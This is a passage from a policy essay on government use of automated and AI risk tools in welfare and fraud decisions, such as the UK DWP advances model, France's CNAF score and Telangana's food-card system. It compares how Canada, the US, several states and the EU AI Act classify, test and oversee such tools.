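The department released its first results, an 11-page analysis, only after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to get them. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, although the department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticized the department for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The department also went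 to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

The published assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about the other eight. The department uses such answers only if at least 70 percent of people give them, a sensible precaution against misleading statistics. But in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal endorsed the principle that an authority without the relevant material has a duty to acquire it. The department could survey a random sample of flagged and unflagged claimants, and a claimant could reasonably ask in court why it hasn't.

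The model flagged more requests from claimants under 35 than from the comparison group, and staff refused a larger share of those it flagged. It also flagged more requests from some other age groups, but staff refused a smaller share of those. It flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff were no more likely to refuse them afterwards. The department promised to retrain the model but kept using it, and reported only "minimal concerns" about discrimination.

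The department's test for a good result is weaker than it sounds. A model passes if the groups it flags more often are also the groups for which its flags are more often right. Suppose it flags 2 percent of requests from one group and staff refuse half of those, while it flags 4 percent from another group and staff refuse 55 percent of those. The model passes because both figures are higher for the second group. Yet it has delayed honest people in 1 percent of the first group's requests and 1.8 percent of the second's. Equality law might allow that difference, but the department should report it. The method also treats staff decisions as correct, although staff can share a bias with the model.

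The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, asked DWP to show that the model did not discriminate by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026, after its staff had visited the department, seen classified information and satisfied themselves that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is roughly the confidential outside check that SyRI lacked. But DWP's own figures show that the model flagged foreigners more often, which can happen even when a model doesn't use nationality. The public can't check the IMA's conclusion, and DWP withholds the model's architecture from the official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

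### The live test of November 2026

The department is now trying AI on a decision that could affect people for longer. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review for correctness. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

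A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristic. The minister replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That answer relies on a distinction between a fraud investigation and other checks, such as the one staff make on a flagged advance. The distinction may be correct, but it left Parliament with no information about error rates.

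Under *Bridges*, the department would still have to look for bias in the new model, even though the model is being tested and staff make the decisions. It could start with the method it already uses for advances, mixing random claims with the chosen ones without telling reviewers which are which. The delay it measured for advances wouldn't tell it much about the effects of reviews, though. Someone already living on a benefit could lose far more than a day if a reviewer asks for documents she doesn't have and stops her payments, as HMRC did to thousands of families receiving Child Benefit.

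### France's family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has used a risk score from zero to one since 2010 to choose which households receiving family and housing benefits to check. About 32 million people live in households that get money from the fund. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the scoring system and found that low income, unemployment and reliance on minimum income support all raised a household's score.

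In October 2024 that group, Amnesty International and 13 other organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it discriminates and that profiling so many people is a disproportionate use of personal data. The second argument doesn't depend on the score's accuracy, because a more accurate model would still process the data of everyone scored, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

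Accuracy matters more to the discrimination claim, where the facts are less one-sided. The fund looks for overpayments, which may be more common among people whose income changes from month to month, so a score that rises with unstable work could be detecting real errors. But those errors are often honest mistakes under complicated rules. The fund could instead reduce them by simplifying its forms or getting income data from employers, and a court applying the third proportionality question would have to ask whether that would work nearly as well. The French claimants can at least argue from the code of earlier versions, whereas the SyRI claimants never saw SyRI's code.

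### Telangana's canceled food cards

The Indian state of Telangana used a system called Samagra Vedika to decide who was too well off for subsidized food. The system matches people's records across government departments to find out, for example, whether a household owns a car. Matching by name is unreliable when many people share names and clerks spell them differently. Al Jazeera reported in January 2024 that the system had confused Bismillah Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The family lost its access to subsidized food.

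Between 2014 and 2019, according to the same investigation, Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million food security cards and rejected about 142,000 new applications without notice. Those decisions may not all have been wrong or caused by the software. In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancellations in the field. The state received 491,899 requests for a new check. By July 2022, it had processed 205,734 of them and found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5 percent.

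If that share held for all 1.86 million cancellations, the state wrongly canceled about 140,000 cards, each of which can feed a whole family. The true number could be higher or lower, because the households that asked for a check weren't a random sample and the state was reviewing its own decisions. The state could have gotten a more reliable figure before anyone lost food by visiting a few hundred randomly chosen homes.

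## Turning the balance into rules: tiers, thresholds and exemptions

A large agency may use hundreds of software tools, and it can't estimate the chance of a defect, the loss per error and the loss from delay for each one. Governments therefore sort tools in advance by features that are easier to check, such as whether a tool affects benefits, and set duties for each category.

### Threshold, tiers or standard

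A threshold imposes the same duties on every tool above a single line and none on tools below it. Tiers use several lines and add duties at each level. A case-by-case standard instead requires the agency to do what is reasonable in the circumstances, and leaves a court or regulator to decide later whether it did. The *Mathews* test and the British duty to have "due regard" to discrimination are both case-by-case standards.

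A standard can fit every tool if the people applying it judge well, but the agency can't be sure beforehand what will satisfy it. A fixed rule is predictable and cheap to apply, but it will misclassify some tools. Suppose an agency has 100 tools, ten of them dangerous. Testing a tool costs $250,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if the tool is dangerous, or $20,000 if it isn't. Deciding case by case whether a tool needs testing costs $20,000 per tool in staff and legal time. The agency could instead test every tool that can stop someone's income. That rule costs almost nothing to apply, catches nine of the ten dangerous tools and needlessly tests ten of the others.

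| Approach | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every tool | $25 million | $11.8 million | −$13.2 million |
| Judge each tool correctly | $4.5 million | $10 million | $5.5 million |
| Judge each tool, but miss half the dangerous ones | $3.25 million | $5 million | $1.75 million |
| Test tools that can stop someone's income | $4.75 million | $9.2 million | $4.45 million |

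Perfect judgment does best, but the officials who judge a tool are often the ones who want to launch it. If they approve half the dangerous tools, the crude rule does better than their judgment. These numbers are invented, and a badly drawn rule could easily do worse than either.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government uses tiers in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to about 97 institutions and covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines this scope broadly, including software with fixed rules, estimates of the probability of fraud, scores that an official merely looks at, and pilots that affect real clients. It excludes programs that only automate a calculation or apply a clear legal criterion, such as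 a minimum age of 18.

A department finds its system's level by filling in a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total, and the 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77. The department adds up its risk points and subtracts 15 percent from the total if it has earned at least 80 percent of the mitigation points. The level depends on the result as a percentage of 169.

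| Level | Score | Peer review before launch | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may make it |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must make it |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must make it |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires the department's most senior official to approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, to approve a level IV system.

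The duty to test is the same at every level. The questionnaire's guidance lists testing and monitoring among the baseline requirements. The 2023 version of the directive required departments to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias and other factors that might unfairly affect the results. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), the draft for the 2025 revision, adds accuracy to what departments must test. It doesn't require more test cases or stronger evidence at level IV than at level I. Canada therefore scales the review, the approval and the human role to the stakes, but hardly scales validation.

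Peer review makes up for some of this. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers check the questionnaire answers, confirm the level and look at evidence of testing, ideally with access to the model. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, which would have made a result like Robodebt's 95 percent much harder to hide. But the department picks the reviewers, who don't have to repeat its tests. Its officials must consider the report before launch, but the guide doesn't say they must fix what the reviewers criticize.

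The scoring also adds up different kinds of risk, so a low score for one can offset a high score for another. The questions about data alone carry 55 points, more than the 52 for impact on people. A system that scored all 60 points available for the decision and its impact would reach only 36 percent, or level II, unless it also scored at least 27 points for things like its data and algorithm. Most benefits systems that use personal data would probably do so, but a simple program working from tidy records might not, even if it could take away someone's home. Setting the level by the worst plausible loss to one person would avoid this problem.

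### The US memoranda

The US federal government uses a threshold. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* called a system "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. Agencies had to test such a system, assess its impact, notify and consult people, and in some cases let them opt out. They had until December 1, 2024 to comply, and those that couldn't had to request an extension by mid-October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

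The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the new memorandum merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", but kept testing before deployment, impact assessments, continuous monitoring and opportunities for human intervention. The definition of high-impact AI still depends on whether the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025).

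An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or hinder critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. The officer can also exempt a pilot. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the pilot must be limited in scale and duration, people must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable. These limits are sensible, but they don't cap the number of cases or stop a pilot from cutting off someone's income. Canada's directive applies in full to a pilot that affects real clients.

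Agencies had to put the practices in place by April 3, 2026 or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. FedScoop also reports that several smaller agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had earlier said they had no high-impact AI. That is plausible for agencies that don't pay benefits to individuals.

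The US memorandum applies to tools an agency was already using, whereas the Canadian directive exempts those from before April 2020 unless the department significantly changes them. Including old tools partly answers the objection that testing rules protect whatever is already in place. However, neither government requires the same evidence about decisions that staff make without software.

The memorandum's biggest limit is that it binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to Michigan's fraud software, Idaho's budget tool or Missouri's phone line, which all belonged to states.

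### State laws

State rules vary. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that required its agencies to assess, before implementing any AI system, whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. The law sets a threshold but requires very little of systems that cross it, because the assessment covers differences between groups and not the overall error rate. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to a case-by-case standard. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including in decisions about essential government services. The legislature postponed the act in August 2025, before anyone had to comply.

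An older federal rule may affect state benefits agencies more than either law. It requires civil servants hired on merit to make benefits determinations, but Ho and colleagues find that federal policy doesn't settle how much of the work software may do before it counts as making the determination. Other federal rules require agencies to decide claims on time. In a surge of claims, a state may have to break one set of rules or the other, and neither set requires it to measure its software's accuracy.

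### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts systems into categories by use. It bans a few practices, requires some systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A benefits agency therefore faces something close to a threshold, because a tool on the list carries the full set of duties and any other tool is mostly free of them.

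An exception covers listed tools that do not materially influence a decision, such as software that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares a file for an official. It doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. A risk score for individual claimants would normally count as profiling, so an agency couldn't qualify for the exception by saying the score only helps staff prepare.

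The Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own software is both. The provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them before anyone puts it into service. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Before a public authority deploys a high-risk system, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must include which groups the system could harm and what the authority will do if harm occurs.

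None of these duties applies to benefits systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act to delay them. The new date for the listed uses is December 2, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The law firm advises businesses to treat the change as extra time, not as a real relaxation of the duties. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticizes the longer wait for important safeguards. EDRi is glad that the fundamental rights assessment was kept, but worries that agencies will be able to fill it with references to their data protection assessments.

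Both descriptions are fair. The text still requires most of what it did, but an agency that launches a fraud model in early 2027 won't have to meet those requirements before launch. Under the 2024 text, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

### One fraud tool under each scheme

The fraud tool in the earlier worked example flags 6,700 of 100,000 claims, and 73 percent of its flags are wrong. Suppose it is a statistical model that uses personal data, and that an official looks at each flag before stopping a payment.

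| Scheme | Does it cover the tool? | What the agency needs before use |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, at level III | Yes, even though an official decides | Published questionnaire, testing for bias, one expert's review, senior approval |
| US federal memorandum | Only if the flag is a principal basis for the decision | Test results, impact assessment, plan for reducing risks |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably, because it profiles people to decide about benefits | Tests against thresholds set in advance, stated accuracy, fundamental rights assessment |
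| Connecticut's 2023 law | Yes, for a state agency | Assessment of discrimination and disparate impact |

The tool could pass under all four schemes, because none sets a maximum false accusation share or any other error limit for fraud tools. In Canada, an expert might well object to a tool whose accusations are usually wrong, and the public could read the objection, but the department could still launch it. A tool that wrongly accused every group at the same rate would probably pass in Connecticut. The EU rule comes closest to requiring a result, because the provider has to commit to thresholds before testing. But the provider chooses those thresholds and could pick a measure that hides the problem, such as the tool's 95 percent accuracy. A regulator would then have to argue that the measure doesn't suit the tool's purpose.

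The schemes also differ on whether they cover the tool if fixed rules replace its statistical model. Canada's directive still does, as long as the tool replaces or assists an official's judgment. According to the EU Act's preamble, the Act should not cover systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The 2024 US memorandum also excluded such systems, and Covington describes the 2025 policies as aimed at software that agencies use mainly for its AI capabilities. Laws with these exclusions would probably not cover MiDAS, which was a set of if-then rules, or Robodebt, which divided one number by another. Both are among the worst failures on record, and people often cite them to justify such laws.

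Even Canada's broader definition might have missed Robodebt, because the officials who wanted to launch the system would have been the first to classify it. Robodebt's designers could have called averaging just a calculation, or a rule the legislation allowed, as two of them believed it was. It is more accurate to say that the system inferred a debt from incomplete evidence, which had been an official's job.

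### Who does the sorting

All these schemes leave the first classification to the organization that wants to use or sell the tool. This is hard to avoid, because outsiders don't know how the tool works. But that organization has a reason to choose the category with lighter requirements.

The Canadian questionnaire's instructions make this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Suppose the fraud tool would score 96 points, or 57 percent, which is level III. If the team doesn't know the answers to questions worth 12 of those points, the score falls to 84, or just under 50 percent, and the tool drops to level II, where the software may make the final decision alone. A department that has looked less carefully at its system can therefore face fewer safeguards. Giving unknown answers the highest score would reverse the incentive.

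The 15 percent deduction can have the same effect. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the fraud tool's 96 points fall to about 82, or 48 percent, which is also level II. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. These are worthwhile, but a department could probably earn enough points without measuring how often the tool flags honest people.

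Peer reviewers are supposed to catch wrong answers, but they only see projects at level II and above. If a department wrongly rates a system at level I, no peer reviewer will see it. Outsiders can still read the published answers, and the Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance. Randomly checking level I projects would help catch these errors.

In the United States, the reclassified uses that FedScoop found could be corrections or attempts to evade the rules. An agency that had labeled a harmless scheduling tool as high-impact would be right to change the label. To tell the difference, the agency would have to explain each change, and someone outside it would have to read the explanation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their AI uses every year and to provide information about waivers. A waiver therefore leaves a record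 that a reclassification might not, which is a good reason to require the same reporting for both.

### Tools that only advise

An agency can also lower a tool's category by describing it as advice. Under the US definition, it might say that the principal basis for stopping a payment is the official's own review of the file, and that the flag only determines which files the official opens. That could be true in an office where staff reject most flags after looking at pay slips, but it would have been false in the Polish job centers, where counselors rarely changed a profile.

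Canada avoids most of this argument by covering any system that gives an official an assessment, score or summary during the decision. The drawback is that many minor tools have to go through the questionnaire. The EU's rule on profiling is narrower but serves the same purpose for risk scores. The European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on the role of human oversight and on interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). Interconnected systems matter because an agency could split one fraud tool into separate programs for matching records, ranking the mismatches and drafting the letters, and describe each as preparatory.

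A rule could instead treat every advisory tool as the decision maker until the agency has shown that its staff catch most of the tool's mistakes. This would cost some money, but only for agencies that claim the benefit of human review.

### Degrees of risk and clear lines

Martin and colleagues think the yes-or-no structure itself is the mistake. They wrote mainly about the 2023 draft of the first OMB memorandum, which covered AI used to "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits. Text recognition software might meet that description, and it would then carry the same duties as a system that denies benefits automatically. One of those duties, public consultation, makes sense for automatic denials but is pointless for a program that searches a file for supporting documents. Martin and colleagues welcomed the final memorandum's clearer definition but objected that the memorandum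 kept the yes-or-no structure.

They are right that requiring the same safeguards for every tool wastes effort, and this can do harm if an understaffed office gives up on a useful tool. They also argue that long lists of procedures can look responsible without addressing the technical causes of errors. They propose instead that agencies scale scrutiny to a tool's autonomy and weigh the burden of each safeguard against its benefit.

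One reply is that whoever does that weighing will often be under pressure to launch, and a clear threshold leaves less to argue about. If a rule requires a published test on 300 random cases for any tool that can stop, cut or reclaim a payment, an auditor can find out in an afternoon whether the agency complied. But an agency required only to apply scrutiny "commensurate" with a tool's autonomy can nearly always produce a memo explaining why a little was enough, as Robodebt's officials did.

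But a line is hard to evade only if it is clear, and "principal basis" is not. The US category's vague boundary and all-or-nothing duties are probably the worst combination, because an agency can escape every duty by slightly changing how it describes a tool. Suppose the full set of duties costs $400,000. Under a single threshold, an agency saves all of it by getting a tool reclassified. If four tiers cost nothing, $50,000, $200,000 and $400,000, moving down one tier saves at most $200,000. Tiers create more boundaries to argue over, but agencies gain less from crossing each one.

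Lawmakers could also combine the two sides by drawing the lines according to what happens to the person, which is fairly easy to observe, and letting the agency choose the test method within each tier. A text recognition program and an automatic denial would then fall into different tiers, and no one would have to estimate how much influence each has. Some tools would still land in the wrong tier. The chatbot that discourages an eligible person from applying never stops a payment, so a rule about payments would miss it unless the drafters added a separate rule for advice to the public.

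### Paperwork without a pass mark

A bad system can satisfy a documentation requirement. Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 entries. They found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries described technical capabilities and efficiency but tended to leave out staff discretion, training and how officials handle uncertainty. They warn that such registers may offer "visibility without contestability". A claimant could learn that a department uses a tool but not how often it is wrong or how to challenge it.

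Das and colleagues studied only the register's descriptions of the systems, so their findings don't show that the tools work badly or that departments lack better records. A register also has a more modest purpose than validation. Journalists and lawyers can use it to learn which systems to ask about, information the accused parents in the Netherlands didn't have.

Governments have a reason for leaving out a required error rate. A limit of 5 percent would be too strict for a tool that decides which honest-looking claims to pay first and far too loose for one that imposes fraud penalties. The right figure also depends on how well staff do without the tool. Lawmakers who had to set a number for each use would probably choose badly, and the numbers would soon be out of date.

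The rule could still require the agency to choose a threshold. Before testing, the agency would publish the highest error rate it would accept, how it would measure errors, the human baseline and what it would do if the system failed. For the fraud tool, it might promise that no more than 10 percent of the flags that lead to a suspended payment would be wrong. An agency could set an easy target, but it would have to defend that target in public, even if it meant that seven of every ten people accused would be innocent. The EU's duty to define thresholds in advance meets part of this requirement, but the thresholds help outsiders only if they are public.

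### Enforcement

The US memorandum tells agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but FedScoop found a handful of agencies still finishing their requirements after the deadline. Some flexibility can be reasonable, because stopping a tool that staff depend on may be worse than letting it run for another month. But that flexibility becomes a problem if agencies learn that the deadline doesn't matter. A claimant would also probably struggle to enforce the memorandum in court, because it is an instruction from the White House to its own agencies.

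The EU Act provides for regulators and large fines, but it lets each member state decide how far the fines apply to public authorities. A country could exempt its own benefits agency from fines. Regulators would still have other powers, such as ordering an agency to correct a system or take it out of use.

Canada's directive used to include a section on the measures that noncompliance could lead to under the federal law on public finances. The 2024 draft revision removed that section, although the law still exists. The directive also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own governing statute. The agency collects taxes and pays the Canada Child Benefit, so one of the country's largest benefits programs is outside the rules.

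By August 2024, more than four years after the directive began to apply, departments had published only 22 impact assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Fifteen months later the register listed 409 AI systems. Many of these systems may not have needed an assessment, because most serve internal purposes, some were still in development, and many may not affect anyone's rights. The government now has both lists, so it could mark each system in the register as covered or not covered by the directive, with a link to the assessment or a sentence explaining why there isn't one. Anybody could then see which departments had skipped a required assessment.
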